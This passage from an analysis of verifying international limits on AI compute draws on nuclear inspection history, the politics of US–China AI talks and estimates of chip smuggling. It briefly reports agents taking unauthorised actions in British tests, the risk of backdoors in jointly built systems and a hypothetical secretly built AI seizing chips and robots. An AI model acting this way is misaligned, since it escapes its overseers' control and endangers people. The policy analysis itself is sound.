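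Inspectors caught North Korea, by contrast, by checking its own declaration against laboratory samples. In 1992 it let the IAEA in and declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from spent reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly accumulates the element americium, so a laboratory can estimate when the separation took place. The samples indicated several occasions between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, though inspectors could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

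A false declaration can help inspectors. Baker argues that detailed reporting forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. But when the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

### The powers that inspectors gained afterwards

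The failure in Iraq pushed governments to give the IAEA more authority. In 1997 they agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They may also take environmental samples nearly anywhere else in the country, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth. These samples can reveal enrichment, which scatters tiny particles that are hard to clean up. A government may reply that it cannot provide access to a place, but it must then try to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

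This resembles a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that another party suspects. Inspectors still need to know where to go. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. The IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

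Baker reports no known major failure of the Additional Protocol, but it has had few real tests because states bent on building a bomb have rarely accepted it. Iran is the main exception. Inspectors there found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning what had happened.

Syria's chemical weapons show a different limit, because inspection eliminated a large declared stockpile but did not find everything else. In September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. The declaration was incomplete, however, and inspectors spent years asking about its gaps. Syrian government forces used sarin again in April 2017.

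### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | What others had to find | Access inside the country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile silos, 1970s | Large fixed launchers | None | Reliable counts, weaker knowledge of quality |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A ten-storey building | None until a tour in 1987 | Found after several years of construction |
| INF missiles, 1988–2001 | Missiles at declared sites | Short-notice visits and gate monitoring | 2,692 destroyed |
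| Iraqi enrichment, before 1991 | Equipment in ordinary buildings | Declared facilities only | Missed until after a war |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Past production | Declared facilities and samples | False declaration exposed, further access refused |
| North Korean tests, 2006–2017 | Underground explosions | None | All six known tests detected |
| Syrian chemical weapons, from 2013 | Stocks and workshops | Wide on paper | Declared stock destroyed, some weapons missed |

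Size and distinctiveness explain much of what outsiders found and what they missed. They found silos, a giant radar and nuclear explosions without entering the country, but missed enrichment equipment in ordinary buildings and weapons work inside Soviet drug factories. A campus of 100,000 AI chips is more like the silos, while a few hundred chips in a warehouse are more like the Iraqi workshops.

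When weapons facilities are hard to recognize, inspectors can instead track a scarce material that the weapon requires. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive, so inspectors can follow the material rather than search every building. Advanced chips are a similar chokepoint for AI, unlike bacteria for biological weapons. But a chip has no equivalent of the americium that builds up in plutonium and shows when it was last purified, and it leaves no particles on the walls of a room after someone removes it.

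Access determines whether inspectors can confirm a suspicion. What they may sample, and whether they may leave the declared site, seem to matter more than how often they visit. In Iraq, years of visits to the wrong buildings achieved little, while in North Korea a few months of sampling were enough to show that the government had lied, though not by how much.

All of this depends on why the regime lets inspectors in. In March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power, Moscow was still denouncing on-site inspection of suspicious activities as espionage. Just over three years later, American inspectors were living outside a Soviet missile plant under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection only as it was opening in other ways, and even that opening did not extend to biological weapons. The treaty is therefore poor evidence about a regime that expects to stay closed.

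Regimes that admitted inspectors but stayed closed are a closer match for a closed, AI-entrenched state, and verification has worked less well against them. Iraq gave wide access only after losing a war. Syria consented under threat of bombing and did not disclose everything, and North Korea refused further access as soon as inspectors found a discrepancy. None of these cases suggests that such a regime would tolerate, for decades, inspections that could catch it cheating.

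### Baker's comparison with AI chips

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to verifying limits on AI would be no greater than those states have already overcome in some nuclear agreement. The argument covers only limits on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, a precedent for governments that may not want to reveal the locations of their data centres. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design, which may ease worries about letting inspectors near secrets. The cost also need not be prohibitive. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of chip inspections at or below what states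 accept for nuclear safeguards.

Nuclear accounting also transfers fairly well to chips. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre declares 20,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Each random check has a 5% chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance that *n* checks all miss is about 0.95^*n*. With 45 checks, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, which matches the lower end of the IAEA's target for its most sensitive material. The method can't detect undeclared chips, just as plutonium accounts in Iraq didn't reveal what was happening in the buildings next door.

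Baker's optimism depends on two preparations. One is developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, work that Baker and colleagues still treated as unfinished in 2025. The other is setting up a modest inspection system early, with the legal authority to grow. Every strong nuclear inspection system began as a weaker one, and the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. Governments have not taken this step for AI chips. In August 2026, Daley still treated even a US–China scheme for declaring large training runs as hypothetical.

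Some of the conditions Baker relied on have weakened since 2023. China's growing chip industry makes it less safe to assume that chipmaking is concentrated. More efficient training also brings violations closer to being possible on small clusters, which Baker's argument was never meant to cover. The nuclear precedents have weakened too. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation during its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

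## Would a closed regime agree to be inspected?

A government may refuse inspectors even when it has no plan to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two rival states, one that could secretly arm and one that wants to be sure it has not. An agreement would spare both an arms race or a war, so there should be terms that leave each better off. But the inspecting state needs enough access to catch cheating, and that access must not reveal so many weaknesses that it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement.

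In the model, the transparency-security trade-off matters more than distrust. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the suspected state could safely open up until it had no way to hide a violation.

### When no level of access works

In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future gains, the suspected state will comply if

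[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the other side notices the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the state's new power becomes known. G is what the state would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

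Suppose that λ is 20%, R is 20, G is 90 and k is 2, in arbitrary units. The right-hand side is then 16 and the left-hand side is 4 + 16τ, so the inspecting state needs at least a 75% chance of noticing an attempt. Suppose also that the inspecting state gains 10 from keeping the agreement, and will break it if it can gain more by exploiting what it has learned. The table gives invented figures for four levels of access.

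| Access | Chance of noticing an attempt | Value of exploiting what inspectors learn in a closed state | The same in an open state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared data centres | 60% | 8 | 2 |
| Short-notice visits elsewhere as well | 80% | 15 | 5 |
| Any place at any time | 95% | 30 | 9 |

No level of access works for the closed state. It can safely allow visits to its declared data centres, but these miss too much cheating, and anything more intrusive gives the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement. The same inspections of the open state reveal less that newspapers haven't already reported, so either of the two most intrusive options would work there. If successful cheating were worth only 50, a 25% chance of detecting it would be enough, and visits to declared data centres would work for the closed state.

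Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain was an open democracy, but it opposed inspections because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The two countries signed only after negotiators devised narrower inspections.

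These cases make the trade-off look common, but the authors chose them for variety rather than at random. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases were but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Where AI falls on two scales

Almost every technology that states have limited by treaty has had some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this overlap makes agreements difficult mainly because of its effect on information. They compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation, and if the technology is also used everywhere, that access exposes many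 secrets unrelated to the agreement. Limits are therefore hardest to agree on when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

Daley treats missile silos and fermenters as opposite extremes. A silo has one obvious purpose and stands apart from the rest of the economy. A fermenter can have civilian or military uses, as the Soviet programme showed, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. He places the computing power used for frontier AI uneasily between the two.

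A large cluster is fairly easy to locate, but as with a fermenter, it is much harder to tell what it is being used for. Even under a FLOP threshold, inspectors have to distinguish training from other work, such as analysing intercepted messages. To do so, they might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload.

AI's civilian and military uses are also closely integrated. One cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. Daley warns that a monitor could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power. The overlap would be even greater in a state that uses AI for policing and administration.

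A government could reduce the overlap by giving up some civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic interwar example, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easy to limit but harmed the civilian economy too much. The AI equivalent would be a ban on all large clusters. A regime that governs through AI would probably lose more from such a ban than most countries would.

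### What inspectors could learn about the regime

Iraq after the Gulf War shows how inspections can threaten rulers personally. Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing largely on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown.

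Saddam's fear of inspections was reasonable, because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents remove him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also ran his personal protection. Most of the visits Iraq blocked were to sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

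Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that it still had weapons programmes to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that fuller inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but this is hard to establish because it assumes that disarmament would have satisfied Washington. Their more modest point is well supported. A regime that turns inspectors away may be protecting itself rather than hiding a weapon, so a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

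A closed, AI-entrenched state would have the same problem inside its data centres. Suppose one cluster runs a commercial chatbot and also matches faces from street cameras for the police. An inspector who checked its workload could learn how many cameras the system uses, how often it fails and which building the police could not do without. A foreign intelligence agency could pass this to dissidents or use it for sabotage. The regime's hold on power depends partly on people not knowing what it can see, so even an accurate and discreet inspection might weaken the regime.

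The regime could move its surveillance systems into separate buildings and ask to exempt them from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend that compromise because Iran might have rejected more monitoring. An exemption for surveillance would be riskier, because chips that match faces can also train models. National surveillance might well need more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break the draft treaty's limit within two weeks. Hardware that reports on chips without revealing their data might eventually solve this problem, if both sides trusted it.

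### Why it might consent anyway

Dictators have their own reasons to worry about AI that nobody can control. Chinese president Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" at a conference in July 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants an international agreement and chose the statements in this memo to show that one is possible, and speeches commit a government to little. But Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that China regards AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international security. A government that had handed its police and administration to AI would have even more to lose if the system stopped obeying it.

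That fear gives the regime a reason to control its own models, which it can do without foreign inspectors. It needs an agreement only if it also fears what other countries are building. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A verified limit would appeal to a country that is behind, because it would also hold back the leader. A country that is ahead, or expects to catch up in secret, has much less reason to accept one.

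Entrenchment might make inspection more tolerable, because foreign governments can do less with what inspectors learn if no one inside the country can overthrow its rulers. Saddam, by contrast, had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts, so a map of his security arrangements was valuable to his enemies. Rulers can also change their minds about the risk. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' resistance to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country's military strength.

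This argument is weaker where the rulers owe their security to the systems that inspectors want to examine. A confident regime might admit inspectors to its commercial data centres, where the benefits of an agreement could outweigh the embarrassment. It would be much less likely to let them examine the computers it uses to watch its population.

An international body could in theory carry out the inspections and report only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing military secrets, if both sides trusted the inspectors to be impartial and to keep everything else secret. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to work roughly like this, but the CIA used them to spy on the Iraqi government, which gives any closed regime an argument for refusing.

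### Better monitoring can reveal more

Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can replace some visits, but argues that the same advances also help the inspecting state to spy. Even if a data centre sends out only regular confirmations that its chips have stayed within the limit, over time these may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and gaps in them may show how reliable the country's computing is. Analysts can compare the confirmations with power use, hiring and satellite images. They can also study the data again years later with better AI, so a cautious government has to allow for what future systems might find.

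Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop. The inspected state releases less because it fears spying, which leaves the other side less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid. A better monitoring system could therefore leave less room for agreement. This remains a prediction, because rival states have never operated such a system for AI. But the 1963 argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections shows how easily a dispute about access can stop a treaty.

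To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that this approach would work against a determined government.

He also considers mutual warning, an easier bargain than a cap. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. A country gains less by cheating when it is allowed to train the model openly. In the worked example, lowering the prize from 90 to 50 had a similar effect and made modest inspections sufficient.

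Daley expects mutual warning to appeal to governments that think the race will continue and that no short lead will become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the country behind would welcome the warnings, but the country ahead would refuse to give its rival time to react. A regime that hopes to use AI to make its rule permanent might well see a lead that way.

Warning is also limited as a safety measure because it allows both countries to build the dangerous model as long as they announce it. The search for hidden chips would still have to continue, since an undeclared run would be a violation. A warning is also of little use if it comes after the developer has trained and copied the model.

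### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to less than Daley's system of mutual warning. The idea of an official AI dialogue came from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced it as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed there that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security.

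Xi visited the White House later that month. The two governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026) calls these "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". The Chinese account added that AI must remain under human control.

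Lonergan points out that none of this includes verification or enforcement, or restrains either country's AI development. She classes it as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. A recent incident shows why such steps could be useful. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an intelligence report, based partly on a chatbot's false answer, linked its cargo to nuclear weapons.

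On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release. A week later the November talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The governments could also exchange methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests. Even this carries some risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work can leak sensitive information, and that one side could plant a backdoor in systems the two build together.

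### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

Open states can cheat too. A free press makes exposure more likely, but an American intelligence agency could run a banned project in a classified data centre that neither reporters nor Chinese inspectors could enter. China would therefore need verification as much as the United States would.

Beijing can also point to American conduct. The CIA used inspections in Iraq for other purposes, and the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001 partly to protect its own secrets. Trump has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Neither statement suggests that he would accept a limit for long. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites British tests in which agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took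 19 unauthorised actions. The tests caused no known harm, but they give China grounds to ask whether American companies can control their own systems.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the United States and China could verify commitments on AI. The paper first turns broad goals into specific claims that someone could check. It then discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These roughly match methods that others have proposed separately: checks by people and institutions, cryptographic evidence of what a computer has done, and monitoring built into chips and data centres.

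The paper says that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, and it calls for the two countries to develop them in ways both can trust. Daley also recommends joint testing before governments commit to fixed positions. He cites as a precedent an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests. Many of those methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to take that long again, and suggests starting with short unofficial exercises.

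## Could such a state keep a large stock of AI chips hidden?

A regime that agreed to inspections would declare some data centres, and the other parties would have to judge whether it had left any out. They could search the country for buildings that might house undeclared chips. They could also work out how many chips the country had ever obtained and compare that number with the inspectors' count.

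### Searching for data centres

A large AI data centre is hard to disguise. Its chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the building needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph the construction, power lines and cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Analysts can also watch the firms that sell transformers and cooling systems, because builders have to order this equipment well in advance, though the firms are harder to follow if they are inside the suspected state.

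Smaller sites are harder to spot by their power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips in one place would draw 120 MW, which would stand out almost anywhere, while 10,000 would draw 12 MW. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use, so a building of that size might well belong to a bank or a phone company.

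The search gets harder each year because newer chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 annually. After three years at that rate, new chips could do the work of a 120 MW stock on about 30 MW. Scattering chips across small clusters also makes sites harder to find, and recent proposals have tightened registration rules in response.

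Public information also leaves large gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that its database covered 10–20% of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters in early 2025. It described its coverage of Chinese companies as "particularly poor" and had located only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies would find more because they have better satellites and can intercept communications. But most of the clusters missing from the database presumably belong to companies that just don't publish details, and a government trying to hide a cluster would take more care.

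### Counting chips instead

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, but they expect counting chips to be more reliable. They doubt that anyone could find every site that matters, and they point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would limit. A treaty that opened every data centre above 5 MW to inspection would send inspectors into hundreds or thousands of buildings. Some would be running classified government networks and most would contain no AI chips, so a closed state would be especially reluctant to allow the inspections.

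Counting AI chips is practical because Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and only a handful of firms supply the processors, memory and lithography machines. According to MIRI, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Other companies then build the chips into servers and sell them to data centres. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 chip factories that inspectors would need to watch.

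Inspectors would first establish how many chips each state had on a starting date, using its declaration, the manufacturers' sales records and visits to data centres. They would then track new chips from the factory to a declared site. MIRI suggests putting cameras in the factories, counting components at different stages of production and checking that defective parts are thrown away. After delivery, inspectors could use further visits and cameras to confirm that the chips had not been moved, or the chips might report their own location.

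To estimate what a state had failed to declare, inspectors would do a subtraction:

undeclared chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips counted at declared sites

An estimate of how many chips a state is hiding is only as reliable as the least certain number used to calculate it. Suppose a state appears to have obtained 2 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors count 1.9 million at its declared sites. If the 2 million could be off by 5% in either direction, the state could be hiding anywhere from zero to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

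Most of the uncertainty is about chips made before the agreement. MIRI is optimistic that inspectors could eventually track "effectively all" new chips, but it expects them to miss some existing ones. A chip hidden in 2025 would still be in the hidden stock in 2030 unless it had worn out or someone had found it.

### A state with its own chip factories

When a state buys its chips abroad, foreign suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers know roughly what they have sold, and the regime can't alter their records. A state that makes its own chips controls the production records, so inspectors would have to trust those records or check them inside its factories.

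China is the obvious example. Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April that China was pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips to applications. But it still depends on foreign technology. Export controls have kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so Chinese factories have had to make advanced processors with older equipment. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled both this memory and dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors, before controls took effect. An opening inventory would therefore have to include components as well as finished chips.

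Published figures give only a rough upper limit on China's own output. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an Epoch AI study of chip smuggling, implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of these were H20s, a weaker chip Nvidia developed to comply with export controls. The rest includes other imports, so Chinese factories had probably supplied well under a million.

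The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, and that leading developers need large numbers of very good chips. This gap matters a great deal in a race to build the best model, but much less to a state that only wants to secretly exceed a low compute limit. Enough Chinese chips to match the computing power of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP about as fast, though they would take up more space and probably use more electricity.

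A closed state without a chip industry would find it much harder to hide a large stock of chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which leaves most other countries with little to hide. Such a state could hardly build an advanced chip factory in secret either, because very few firms sell the machines and materials it would need. It would have to stockpile chips before the agreement or smuggle them in afterwards.

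### What smuggling into China shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers. This smuggling is the best real-world test so far of whether outsiders can count chips that someone is trying to hide. Epoch AI used two separate methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

One estimate starts with chips leaving the legal market. Epoch AI used indictments and news investigations to build a database of alleged diversions, reduced the numbers to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased them to allow for undiscovered cases. The other estimate starts with chips on sale inside China. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, so the researchers multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance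 for buyers who didn't use a dealer. They ran simulations for both methods, drawing each uncertain number at random many times.

| Epoch AI's estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diverted chips | About 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | About 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | About 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

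The combined median is about a third of China's total AI compute. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10,000 entering the country every eight days.

The documented cases add up to nearly 300,000, but two of them make up about nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China, although other passages suggest the real figure was at least half the total. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Chip accounting thus revealed a gap of about 50,000 processors, but it did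 not show where they had gone, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

The figures also depend heavily on how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI assumes investigators have detected about a quarter of all chip smuggling, with a plausible range of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%). It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

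Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. But Epoch AI took much of its method for estimating sales from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on CNAS's work for a third estimate. If CNAS's assumptions about dealers were wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

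This evidence does not predict how many chips would escape a treaty with inspections. The export controls are American law, and China never agreed to enforce them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and no international inspectors were counting chips in Chinese data centres. Under an agreement, smuggled chips would have to stay out of every declared site, which would make them harder to use. Many of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate may be running in ordinary commercial data centres, where an inspector could have found them quite easily.

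In other respects, a closed state would be harder to investigate. The known smugglers were mostly private brokers and companies, and a government could smuggle with far more money and secrecy. Researchers have also relied on China being surprisingly open. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. It also used trade data to trace 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. If a regime published no procurement records and kept reporters from talking to dealers, investigators would have only the evidence they could find abroad. Even with evidence from inside China, the high end of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the low end.

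### How many chips might escape an agreement

A member of MIRI's technical governance team expects that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected under a treaty with inspections. He calls this "my guess" and adds that nobody knows, and MIRI gives no calculation behind the range. He also assumes that governments fear advanced AI enough to accept fairly invasive inspections, which a closed regime might not.

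The practical difference between the two ends is very large. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips deliver about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. (The earlier figure of 28 hours for a cluster this size assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.) The table applies the same assumptions to larger stocks and uses Scher and Thiergart's figure for power. It treats each stock as if all its chips could work together efficiently, so the times for the largest stocks are too short.

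| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Computing in a year, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, the low end of the guess | 12 MW | 2.9 days | 125 |
| 30,000, or 1.5% of a stock of 2 million | 36 MW | 23 hours | 375 |
| 500,000, the high end of the guess | 600 MW | 84 minutes | 6,200 |
| 660,000, the median estimate for smuggling into China | 790 MW | 64 minutes | 8,200 |

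A single site drawing 600 MW would be hard to miss, so a state probably could not run a stock at the high end of the guess in one place for long undetected. A stock at the low end would draw an ordinary amount of power but could still train about 40 models the size of DeepSeek-V3 in a year. If inspectors found 98.5% of a stock of 2 million chips, the remaining 30,000 would still be enough to break the draft treaty's limit in a day.

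MIRI is somewhat reassured that hidden chips would wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how quickly they fail. If half of a hidden stock fails every five years and training methods keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, a given capability will need 243 times less compute after five years. The surviving half could then do work that would once have taken more than a hundred times the original stock. Wear would shrink what the stock could do only if methods improved by less than about 15% a year, so MIRI's reassurance depends on limiting research or keeping new ideas from reaching the hidden project.

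### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, has a more detailed exercise. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can audit.

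In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains the assumed success rate. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. It then assumes that China has deliberately hidden the other 1.5% and is using those chips to train the most dangerous AI it can. In the branch of the scenario where this happens, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Those 500,000 would be 1.5% of a national stock of about 33 million.

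The team calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a discussion below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a team member estimated that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and a roughly 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The same person estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal itself would dissolve or badly weaken by then.

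A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under two hours, yet take more than ten years to become decisive in Plan A. The two proposals make different assumptions about how much compute is dangerous. Plan A lets monitored AI keep improving, so a state that cheats has to overtake everyone else, while MIRI's draft tries to stop anyone from getting much beyond existing models. If a modest training run could produce something catastrophic, a covert project could be dangerous even if it progressed slowly.

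Some critics think such a state could keep a large stock of chips hidden. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, so limits on giant data centres would achieve very little. The scenario's defenders replied that Plan A does try to slow research on better algorithms, and that sudden advances that need far less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. Their rarity is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but an entrenched state might keep its stock hidden for much longer.

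Another commenter worried less about covert projects, thinking spies would probably expose them, but argued that Plan A would help any that succeeded. The commenter's concern was that the plan allows the world to build huge numbers of chips and robots, which a secretly built AI could seize. This commenter preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain. One of the scenario's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 processors might matter more if the supply chain were dismantled, since the project could keep improving while everyone else stood still. Plan A also relies on a deterrent, the threat that rivals would destroy each other's declared compute if the deal collapsed.

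Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust each other's opening declarations of compute, and that many of the systems for checking them do not exist yet. The 98.5% figure depends on chips being in conspicuous buildings or in the sales records of cooperating companies. A closed state with its own factories would supply many of those records itself. If it hid 10% of a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.5%, its covert project would start with 3.3 million, nearly seven times what the scenario assumes, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

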